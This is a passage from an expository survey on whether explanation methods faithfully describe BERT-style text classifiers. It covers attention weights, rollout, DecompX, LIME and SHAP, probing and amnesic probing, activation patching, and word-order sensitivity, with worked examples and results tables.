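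The third test trained a network, with one set of parameters for all texts, to reproduce the original's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible. On long film reviews, it matched the original's F1 score with an average attention divergence of 0.41. Alternative attention weights therefore existed even under this restriction, but they were less extreme than those chosen separately for each text.

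For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The F1 scores show how useful each set of weights was:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
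| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the adversary's on three of the four tasks, so they aren't arbitrary. This shows that they pick out words informative about the label, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. The adversary's weights could be useless to another network and still accurately describe where the adversary attends.

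How to interpret the adversary depends on whether one assumes that models with the same predictions reason alike, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Under this assumption, attention fails as an explanation, because two networks with nearly the same outputs had very different attention weights. Without it, the difference in weights may reflect a real difference in how the networks work.

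Others doubted attention on more practical grounds. Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and measured the effect on the predictions. They concluded that attention is a noisy, unreliable guide to a word's importance, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) report in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. In *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone should use attention for this purpose when saliency methods, such as gradients, already exist to score the input.

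Lopardo and colleagues also review later work on transformers. Wen and colleagues trained transformers on a formal language of nested brackets and found that one layer's attention can be almost random while the model remains accurate. Clark and colleagues (2019) showed that BERT's attention reflects syntax. This makes attention useful for studying what BERT has learned about grammar, but it does not explain why a classifier labelled a review negative.

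### What attention leaves out in a one-layer transformer

Lopardo and colleagues took a transformer small enough to analyse exactly. It classifies a text with one attention layer of $K$ heads. The input vector $e_t$ of each token is the sum of a word vector and a position vector, as in BERT, and only the query $q$ of [CLS] matters for the output:

$$f(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}W_\ell^{(i)}\sum_t\alpha_t^{(i)}v_t^{(i)}$$

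Here $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ is the attention that [CLS] gives to token $t$ in head $i$, $v_t^{(i)}$ is the token's value vector, and $W_\ell^{(i)}$ contains the output weights that turn a value vector into a single number. The text counts as positive if $f(x)$ is above zero.

For this model, the gradient with respect to a token's input vector is exactly

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_t^{(i)}\left[(W_v^{(i)})^{\top}(W_\ell^{(i)})^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_\ell^{(i)}\Big(v_t^{(i)}-\sum_s\alpha_s^{(i)}v_s^{(i)}\Big)(W_k^{(i)})^{\top}q\right]$$

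where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce the values and keys. The first term in the brackets covers the change in the token's value, and the second covers the change in its attention. More attention to a token raises the output only if the token's value is more positive than the weighted average of all the values. Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_t$, which explains why gradients and attention can correlate in such a model.

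The first term differs between words only in $\alpha_t$. Multiplying it by the input vector gives $\alpha_tW_\ell v_t$, the word's attention weight times the effect of its value on the output. CP-LRP would give the same score here because it holds the attention weights constant.

Lopardo and colleagues then derived the limit of LIME's scores as the number of masked texts grows, with a large bandwidth and with [UNK] in place of each removed word:

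$$\beta_j\approx\frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}W_\ell^{(i)}\Big(\alpha_j^{(i)}v_j^{(i)}-\alpha_{h,j}^{(i)}v_{h,j}^{(i)}\Big)$$

The index $h$ stands for [UNK] at the position of word $j$, and $\alpha_{h,j}$ is the attention [UNK] would get there in a text made up only of [UNK] tokens. LIME thus compares attention times value for the word with the same product for [UNK], even though it has no access to either quantity.

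Suppose there is one head, and [UNK] has attention 0.01 and a value that the output weights turn into 0.5. A word with attention 0.03 and an output value of 2 scores 1.5 × (0.06 − 0.005) = 0.083. A second word has more attention, 0.04, but the output weights cancel its value vector, so $W_\ell v_j=0$ and it scores 1.5 × (0 − 0.005) = −0.008. If the [UNK] term is negligible, the second word's LIME score is near zero, but an attention heatmap would still show it as more important than the first. In one of the paper's examples, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, but no other method did. LIME and gradient times input also showed that "questionable" counted against the positive label, which attention could not show because it is always positive.

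The LIME formula omits one effect that the gradient formula includes. Because the attention weights sum to one, a word that receives attention leaves less for the others, even if its own value is zero. Suppose every token, including [UNK], has an output value of 1. Any weighted average of these values is 1, so masking never changes the output and LIME's score for every word should be zero. But the LIME formula gives 1.5 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.03 to a word with attention 0.03 where [UNK] would get 0.01. The proof treats the effect of masking a word on each other token as negligible, but these small effects can add up over a long text. A high-attention word with a cancelled value is therefore guaranteed a score near zero only if the values of the other tokens also average about zero.

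The LIME result also assumes that the text has no repeated words and is long but still fills only a small part of the model's window. In the model, [CLS] attends to the padding that fills the rest of the window, which BERT normally prevents. In tests with repeated words, the formula closely matched LIME's scores for a 99-token review. A more important limitation for BERT is that the model has only one layer and no non-linear feed-forward block. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could accumulate over several layers. The theorems give a convincing reason not to read attention weights alone as word scores, but they do not establish that LIME is faithful for a twelve-layer BERT.

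### Following attention through the layers

In a deeper model, [CLS] can receive information about a word indirectly, through another token that attended to it in an earlier layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to count these routes. The simpler one, attention rollout, averages the attention weights of each layer over the heads. Each layer also adds a token's incoming vector to the output of attention, so rollout assumes that half of the result comes from attention and half from the token itself:

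$$\hat A_\ell=\tfrac12A_\ell+\tfrac12I$$

Multiplying these matrices over the layers gives the share of each input token in each final vector.

Take a text with only two tokens, [CLS] and "bad", and a model with two layers. The rows show which token is attending and the columns which token it attends to, with [CLS] first:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

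Averaging each matrix with the identity gives

$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.36\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

The score of "bad" is the top right entry of the product, 0.36. It is the sum of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which reached [CLS] in the first layer and stayed there, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which reached it in the second. The last layer's attention alone would have given 0.2.

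The other method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from each input token to the final [CLS]. For "bad", the first route carries at most 0.3 and the second at most 0.1, so the score is 0.4. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved in 2021 that attention flows are Shapley values, but these values divide up the flow through the attention graph, not the classifier's log odds.

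Rollout's result depends heavily on the assumption of equal halves. If attention supplied only a fifth of each vector in the example, the score of "bad" would fall from 0.36 to 0.15. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the actual proportions in 2021 and found that tokens keep much more of their own information than they take from other tokens.

### From weights to the lengths of vectors

Rollout also ignores the value vectors, which Lopardo and colleagues' formulas show to be essential. Kobayashi and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2020. Instead of the weight alone, they took the length of the vector that token $j$ sends to token $i$,

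$$\Big\lVert\sum_h\alpha_{ij}^{h}f^h(x_j)\Big\rVert$$

where $f^h(x_j)$ is the value vector of $j$ in head $h$ after the head's output matrix. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 then scores 0.06, while one with a weight of only 0.1 and a vector of length 5 scores 0.5. Their later version added the token's own incoming vector and the layer normalisation that follows attention.

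Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended this to the second layer normalisation in each layer and combined the layers by rollout. They left out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because it is not linear. To evaluate the result, they fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and gradient times input. The tasks were sentiment (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain):

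| Quantity combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, half from the token itself | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| … plus the token's own vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| … plus the first layer normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both layer normalisations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

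Raw attention had almost no relation to the gradient scores in these BERT classifiers, even after rollout. Including the value vectors made a large difference. The drop in the fifth row came from a few very large weights in the first layer normalisation, whose effect the second layer normalisation partly cancels. Including more of the network can therefore make an explanation worse if the effect of the added part depends on another part that is still left out.

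The correlations show that GlobEnc agrees with gradient times input, but they don't establish that it is more faithful. The reference scores were also lengths, which have no sign, so a method could match them without distinguishing words that support the label from words that count against it.

Two other methods changed how to measure one token's contribution to another within a layer. ALTI (Ferrando et al., 2022) compares each token's vector with the attention block's whole output and gives a higher score to vectors closer to it, so a long vector does not automatically get a high score. Value Zeroing (Mohebbi et al., 2023) sets a token's value vector to zero in one layer and measures how much the other tokens' output vectors change direction. This small internal intervention reruns the whole layer, so it includes the feed-forward network. Both methods still need rollout to get from single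 layers to the whole model.

### Carrying each token's share to the output

Rollout reduces every vector to one positive number before moving to the next layer. Suppose "bad" reaches [CLS] by two routes, one carrying the vector (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0). The vectors cancel, so "bad" has no effect on the result, but rollout adds their lengths and gives "bad" a high score.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. They split the vector of every token $i$ in every layer $\ell$ into one part for each input token $k$:

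$$x_i^{\ell}=\sum_k x_{i\Leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

At the input, each token's vector comes entirely from that token. After that, each vector can be split into parts that came from different tokens, and an attention layer scales every part of a vector by the same weight. If the attention weight from [CLS] to "bad" is 0.3, [CLS] receives 0.3 times each part of the vector of "bad", including the part that came from "not" in an earlier layer. Layer normalisation can also be applied to each part separately if its standard deviation is held fixed at the value the network computed. Splitting the output of the feed-forward network requires an approximation.

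DecompX continues through the classification head, the final part of the network that turns the vector of [CLS] into logits. Each input token then has a positive or negative score for every label, and its scores for a label add up to that label's logit:

$$y_c=\sum_k y_{c\Leftarrow k}$$

DecompX has no separate constant, so whatever the model would return for an empty text is spread over the tokens too, including [CLS].

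DecompX and CP-LRP compute the same word scores, apart from differences in how they handle biases and activation functions. Both hold the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization constant, which leaves almost the same simplified network. DecompX passes each token's share forwards through this network, and CP-LRP passes relevance backwards.

### How the decompositions compared with gradients

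Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT with the same three tasks and with QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Their deletion test replaced the highest-scored tokens with [MASK] and measured the average drop in the predicted label's probability over several masking rates. Higher scores are better:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
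| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

GlobEnc did slightly worse than gradient times input on all four tasks, roughly as its high correlation with those scores would suggest. ALTI beat integrated gradients on two tasks and lost on two. DecompX clearly beat the other methods on all four tasks. Keeping only the 10% of tokens that DecompX scored highest lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89%, compared with a drop of 15.6 points for the best gradient method.

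The last row suggests that much of this lead comes from using signed scores for a particular label. Without the classification head, DecompX can only use the length of each token's vector, which has no sign and isn't tied to a label. It then does about as well as integrated gradients on three tasks and worse than both gradient methods on SST-2. The gradient scores in the table also have no sign, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced them to a length for each token; summing the 768 entries would have kept the sign. A method without signed scores may mask a word that counts against the predicted label, which tends to raise the label's probability instead of lowering it. The experiment therefore shows that signed scores for a particular label do much better on this test, but not that decomposition beats a gradient method that keeps the sign.

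Modarressi and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP, citing earlier reports that these methods were inefficient and unreliable. The omission matters because both did far better than integrated gradients in Leemann and colleagues' tests. Modarressi and colleagues did include Value Zeroing in their tests on RoBERTa, where it performed poorly over the whole model. Its developers had evaluated it on grammar tasks in a different format, and Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have contributed to the poor result.

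### How to split a non-linear step

A weighted sum divides naturally into contributions, but an activation function does not. If a neuron receives 3 from one word and −2 from another, the function acts on the total of 1, and nothing in the network says how much of the result belongs to each word. DecompX draws a straight line from the origin to the point where the function was evaluated. Its slope is the output divided by the input, and every token's part gets multiplied by the same slope:

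$$\theta=\frac{f_{\text{act}}(x)}{x}$$

BERT's activation function, GELU, is close to a simpler one that returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero. With the simpler function, the neuron in the example returns 1, the slope is 1, and the words get contributions of 3 and −2. Their Shapley values for the same step are 2 and −1. Both pairs sum to 1, so requiring contributions to add up to the output doesn't determine which pair to use.

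The choice can hide a word's effect entirely. Suppose "bad" adds 3 to a neuron's input and "not" adds −4. The total is −1, so the neuron returns 0, the slope is 0, and DecompX assigns both words 0 at this step. Yet the neuron would have returned 3 without "not". Shapley values would assign 1.5 to "bad" and −1.5 to "not", which at least shows that "not" switched the neuron off.

Modarressi and colleagues reply that they put completeness and efficiency first. Using the same slope for every part guarantees that the parts still add up to the real vector, and it takes little computation. They say a separate slope for each part might describe the function more accurately but would require more justification, and they regard their test results as sufficient support for the simple rule. On most tasks, including the feed-forward network this way worked better than omitting it. Without it, DecompX's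 score fell from 0.627 to 0.494 on SST-2, though it hardly changed on QNLI. Modarressi and colleagues did not compare the rule with another way of splitting the activation function, so their results cannot show that this split is the right one.

Biases, the constants that each layer adds, require another such choice because they come from no token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of its dot product with each token's part. If the dot products are 3 and −1, the tokens get three quarters and one quarter of the bias. Leaving out the biases changed the deletion scores very little and slightly improved them on three of the four tasks. However, it affected the zero point, and therefore which words appeared to support or oppose the label. The rule for dividing biases therefore matters more to users who read the colours of the highlights than to those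 who only look at the ranking.

Like CP-LRP, DecompX also omits any effect that one word has on the attention given to another, which may matter more for context than either of these choices. Suppose the value of "bad" lowers the log odds by 2 times the attention weight it gets from [CLS], and this weight is 0.9 without "not" but 0.1 with it. If all the other tokens have values of zero, the log odds are −1.8 without "not" and −0.2 with it. Masking "not" therefore lowers the log odds by 1.6, but DecompX attributes −0.2 to "bad" and 0 to "not".

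## Changing internal representations to find what the model uses

A better way of dividing up attention might give "not" a fairer score, but that score would still be a number attached to a word. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy". To prefer "is" over "are", it should treat "author" as the subject, although "teachers" is closer to the gap. A high score for "author" shows that the word mattered, but not whether BERT identified the subject or favours the first noun in a sentence. Some researchers think a faithful explanation has to describe what the model works out between its input and its output, such as "this noun is the subject", so they look for these intermediate results in the hidden vectors.

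### What a probe can show

Researchers usually start by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from BERT's hidden vectors while keeping BERT's weights fixed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's last hidden layer to distinguish twelve parts of speech. It labeled 92% of words correctly, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label.

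A probe's success does not show that BERT uses the information. The probe can combine the 768 entries of a vector in any way that helps it predict the label, even if no part of BERT combines them that way. Elazar and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang, who found that probes can beat chance even on linguistically meaningless labels.

### Removing a property

Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the property from the vectors and checked whether BERT's predictions got worse. They call this amnesic probing. If a linear probe separates nouns from other words along a direction $w$ of length one, subtracting the vector's component in that direction makes this probe useless:

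$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

For example, with $w=(1,0)$, the vector (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). A new probe may still predict the property from another direction, so the procedure repeats until new probes do hardly better than guessing the most common label. This method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

Any damage to a vector can make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In their first tests, BERT saw the complete sentence and had to name each word from its last hidden vector, which it did correctly 94% of the time. A probe could identify the first word of a phrase from these vectors with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse, so the final prediction step did not need it. Earlier layers may still have used it. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word and removed information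 about phrase boundaries from middle layers instead, predictions got somewhat worse.

Their results for grammar looked more dramatic but were harder to interpret. To remove grammatical relations such as "subject" and "object", INLP took out 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries, and removing as many random directions was almost as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than INLP for two of three properties. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label: the difference between the average vector of the words with that label and the average of all the others. The table gives BERT's accuracy in naming words after each removal, in percent, starting from 94.1:

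| Property removed | INLP (2020 results) | Random directions, same number | Mean projection (2025 results) | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed part of speech (45 labels) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Basic part of speech (12 labels) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With mean projection, random removal has almost no effect, so the evidence that BERT uses all three properties is much stronger. But the apparent importance of grammatical relations falls from 87 percentage points to 15. It falls to 7 with a third method, LEACE, which provably removes all the information that a linear probe could find. Amnesic probing can therefore show that a property matters, but how much it seems to matter depends heavily on the removal method.

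### Replacing a property with its opposite

A more demanding test is to change the property and predict the specific mistake that should follow. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". The gap is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". If BERT relies on the clause boundary, making it treat the gap as inside the clause should make it more likely to predict "are", to agree with "officers".

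Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. In one layer at a time, they moved the vector of [MASK] to the "inside" side of all eight and let the remaining layers run as usual. The altered vector is called a counterfactual representation. At layer 7 of the smaller BERT, this change raised the probability of the wrong verb by 14 percentage points, from about 8%. Moving the vector further to the "outside" side lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but it was already low. In sentences where BERT had originally given the wrong verb the higher probability, the drop was up to 16 points.

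The edit had no significant effect where the boundary should not matter, for example when both nouns were plural. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Probes could detect the boundary in every layer, but only edits in the middle layers shifted BERT's verb predictions in the direction English grammar predicts. Even with edits at layer 7, the wrong verb remained much less likely than the right one. BERT may also have used other information about the subject, or it may encode the boundary partly in ways that eight directions cannot capture.

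Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got a much larger effect by reversing whether the subject was singular or plural. With $b_j$ for the directions that encode number and $\lambda_j$ for the vector's coordinate along each, the edit is

$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j b_j$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the information, and setting it to 2 flips the sign of each coordinate, so that 1.5 becomes −1.5. Hao and Linzen's strongest version used eight directions and $\alpha=5$, which turns 1.5 into −6. Applied to all the vectors in layer 8, it reduced BERT's accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" from 91.7% to 15.4%. Removing the information would have left accuracy at about 50%.

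Editing only the subject's vector in layer 8 left 57.5% of BERT's choices correct. Hao and Linzen found the reason by separating two kinds of sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and editing its vector alone in the early layers reversed nearly every choice. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows it. There, editing "author" alone had no effect, and neither did editing both words, because BERT had spread the information over other positions. This also casts doubt on tests of attribution methods that count the subject as the right word to highlight, since an explanation that highlighted "admires" might be faithful and still fail the test.

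In the top layers, directions learned from the subject's vectors stopped working, but directions learned at the gap worked very well, reducing accuracy to 7.6% at layer 12. The experiments trace one piece of information from the subject, through the middle of the sentence, to the gap, where BERT uses it. The pattern also held in 25 other copies of BERT pre-trained from different random starting points.

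### Copying activations from one sentence to another

Activation patching requires no probe. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and observes the output. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses pairs of sentences for subject–verb agreement to explain the method. Take the sentence about the author and a second version that begins "The authors". Suppose the log odds of "is" against "are" are 3 for the original and −2 for the altered version. The researcher runs the altered version again, but with the subject's layer-4 vector from the original, and gets 1. The patch has recovered

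$$\frac{1-(-2)}{3-(-2)}=\frac35$$

of the difference between the two runs.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the altered run into the intact one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this "noising" and the version above "denoising". The two can give different results. If two attention heads both carry the subject's number and either is enough, restoring one in the altered run recovers everything, but corrupting one in the intact run changes nothing. Occlusion had the same problem with "superb" and "brilliant". Interactions remain a problem inside the model because components, like words, can duplicate or depend on each other.

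Geiger and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used patching to study negation. Their BERT classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "She owns a pug" implies "She owns a dog", but negating both sentences reverses the implication. A model can solve the task with a simple procedure that determines which of the two words is more general, then reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not". They tested whether BERT computes the relation between the words as a separate step.

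Probes could read this relation from 34 of the 36 vectors that Geiger and colleagues examined, so they hardly narrowed the search. The researchers took one promising vector, that of the changed word in layer 3, and swapped it between every pair of examples, which required about 7 million runs. If BERT follows the procedure, the answer should reverse exactly when the two examples have opposite word relations. This held for every pair within a group of 98 examples, and within smaller groups of 63, 47 and 37. Such groups would almost never arise by chance. But 7 million pairs correspond to about 2,600 examples, so even the largest group covers less than 4% of the examples. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT partially implements the procedure, and point out that it might store the relation elsewhere for other examples. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed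 Neural Representations* (2023) later studied the same task with a method that learns which parts of a layer's vectors to swap.

Recent work tries to identify circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) describes one in a BERT-based model that scores how well a document answers a search query. Some attention heads match words in the query to related words in the document. Later heads appear to add up the matches and give rarer words more weight, much like BM25, a standard formula in search engines. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) examined a text classifier that had learned to associate an actor's name with a label, and traced the association to the first feed-forward layer and a few late attention heads.

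Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for the numbers in BERT's [CLS] vectors that indicate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They trained a linear detector on all 9,216 numbers from the twelve layers and selected fewer than 100 of them. Copying these from a machine-written text into the vectors of a human-written one changed the detector's prediction in 1% to 8% of cases, depending on which language model had written the text. That is 10 to 16 times as often as with randomly chosen numbers, but it is a low rate for numbers that Blicharz and Grunwald call sufficient to drive the predictions. They also fed the patched vectors straight into the detector rather than through BERT's later layers, so the experiment shows what the detector uses but gives little evidence of how BERT computes it.

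### SHAP scores compared with steering

Interventions can also check attribution scores, if both apply to the same internal parts. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, made this comparison for GPT-2 Small, a text generator, using a sparse autoencoder. This separate network is trained to rewrite each hidden vector as a sum of a few active "features" out of thousands, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the features in layer 7, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' predictions. They then strengthened one feature at a time, which is called steering, and measured how far GPT-2's next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

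Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP score had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the measured effect of steering for a linear probe, and 0.28 for a small neural network. The score's sign did not predict the direction of the effect (correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant). Different attribution methods' scores agreed better with each other (0.42 to 0.80 for the neural network) than with the effects of steering.

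These figures are weaker evidence against SHAP than they seem. SHAP explained the probes, while steering measured GPT-2, and a probe may rely on features that GPT-2 itself ignores. The missing direction has a further cause in the way the scores were averaged over sentences. For the linear probe, the average SHAP score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean activation in the test sentences and $\mu_j$ is its mean in a background sample. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the means is mostly chance, and so is its sign. A feature with a weight of +2 and means of 0.48 and 0.50 gets −0.04, even though it always pushes the probe towards "positive". The probe's raw weights, which avoid this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect. SHAP scores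 for individual sentences also predicted direction better than the averages did.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on known changes to a sentence. It identified the features whose activation had changed fairly well when they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, scoring 0.79 where chance is 0.5, but it scored only 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

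### Unnatural vectors, backup routes and cost

An edited vector may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. Masked texts raise the same worry, but here the edits can be extreme. Hao and Linzen's strongest setting multiplies the original coordinates by −4, and the setting Ravfogel and colleagues used does the same to the coordinates it reverses. In both studies, milder edits led to similar conclusions. Hao and Linzen also applied their edit to words that have no singular or plural, and BERT predicted them as well as before. Editing eight random directions instead made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, 53 times higher on average. This is good evidence that the edit changed grammatical number and little else. Patching copies values from a real text instead of inventing them, but a vector that combines parts of two texts may still be unnatural.

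The model may also compensate for the change. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it, and probe accuracy there fell by only about 6 to 13 percentage points. When Blicharz and Grunwald replaced their selected numbers with average values, the detector kept most of its accuracy. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes tiny transformers trained on subject–verb agreement. In three training runs, blocking a single attention link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%. In another run, blocking that link was not enough to do this, because part of the information took a different route.

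Researchers usually treat positive and negative results differently. If reversing a property in the representation reverses the output, they conclude that the model uses that property. If the output doesn't change, they may have edited the wrong directions or missed a second route by which the property affects the output. Hao and Linzen point out that BERT might use a linear encoding that INLP cannot detect. Ravfogel and colleagues also urge caution about negative results, because BERT's later layers are non-linear and may transform an edited vector in ways that a linear method cannot account for.

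Results also depend on which replacement is used. Replacing "author" with "authors" can reveal where BERT stores the subject's number, but replacing it with "doctor" cannot, because both are singular. Word scores also depend on a contrast, which makes this less of an objection, though their users tend not to notice that the software has compared "author" with [MASK] or an empty vector.

Cost is a more serious obstacle to explaining individual predictions. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, patching $k$ components for $n$ examples takes on the order of $nk$ runs. Testing BERT's 144 attention heads on 1,000 pairs of sentences would take 144,000. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient,

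$$\Delta F\approx(a'-a)\cdot\nabla_aF$$

where $a$ is a component's current activation and $a'$ is the one to copy in. One backward pass then covers all the components. But this is the same straight-line estimate as gradient times input, and it fails in the same way when the slope is flat. For small models, full patching can be quick enough. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports recovering a known circuit in GPT-2 small in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, using 30 pairs of sentences. Thinking of the right pairs takes longer, particularly when nobody knows yet what the model might be computing.

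### Which questions each approach answers

Word scores are more useful than changing internal representations when someone has a single surprising label and no theory about it. They can draw attention to a word that nobody would have thought to test, such as a director's name. A model's outputs alone can show that it ignores a word. Before Geiger and colleagues gave BERT extra training on negation, it was right on 94.4% of their examples without "not" and on 2.2% of those with it, so it was evidently answering as if "not" were absent.

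Finding out how a model gets from input to output requires interventions. The two classifiers described earlier return identical log odds for every text, but in one, "not" reverses the effect of "bad" in an early layer, while in the other, a late layer detects the pair. To tell them apart, a researcher could take the vector of "bad" from just after the early layer in "not bad" and copy it into the same position in a run on "[MASK] bad". The first classifier should lean towards "positive", because the copied vector already carries the reversal. The second should stay negative, because there is still no "not" for its late layer to detect.

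## How far BERT's predictions depend on word order

Copying vectors between runs can show how BERT combines "not" with "bad", but a list of word scores does not show whether their order matters. How much this omission matters depends on the classifier. If shuffling the words of a review barely changes the classifier's log odds, scores that ignore order leave out little. But if the log odds change a great deal, the scores omit part of the reason for the label. Masking cannot distinguish these cases, as the "A B" example showed, so researchers have to rearrange the words.

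### Shuffling one sentence at a time

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) did this with classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a lighter variant of BERT. They used tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. The tasks include classifying sentiment (SST-2) and judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one text implies another (RTE), and whether two questions (QQP) or two sentences (MRPC) mean the same thing.

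For each model, they kept only examples that it classified correctly, with equal numbers from both labels, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would give 50%. They then shuffled the words of one sentence and left any second text alone. In a milder test, they only swapped two random nouns. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed correct, averaged over the three models and, for shuffling, ten random shuffles:

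| Task | Two nouns swapped | Single words shuffled | Three-word chunks shuffled | Sensitivity score (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 71.8 | 50.7 | 56.4 | 0.99 |
| RTE | 85.9 | 75.7 | 85.2 | 0.49 |
| QQP | 86.9 | 83.2 | 89.0 | 0.34 |
| MRPC | 96.5 | 83.9 | 89.4 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 0.32 |
| QNLI | 94.3 | 89.4 | 95.3 | 0.21 |

The last column is Pham and colleagues' word-order sensitivity score. If $p$ is the accuracy after shuffling and $b$ the accuracy of guessing, both in percent, the score is

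$$s=\frac{100-p}{100-b}$$

For RTE this gives (100 − 75.7)/50 = 0.49. A score of 0 means shuffling changed no labels, and a score of 1 means accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Only CoLA, which tests grammar, came close to 1. On the other five tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same after shuffling. Pham and colleagues conclude that most models trained on GLUE behave much like bags of words. RoBERTa was more sensitive to word order on ANLI, a harder set of implication problems with three labels, where it scored 0.63.

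### What a surviving label can hide

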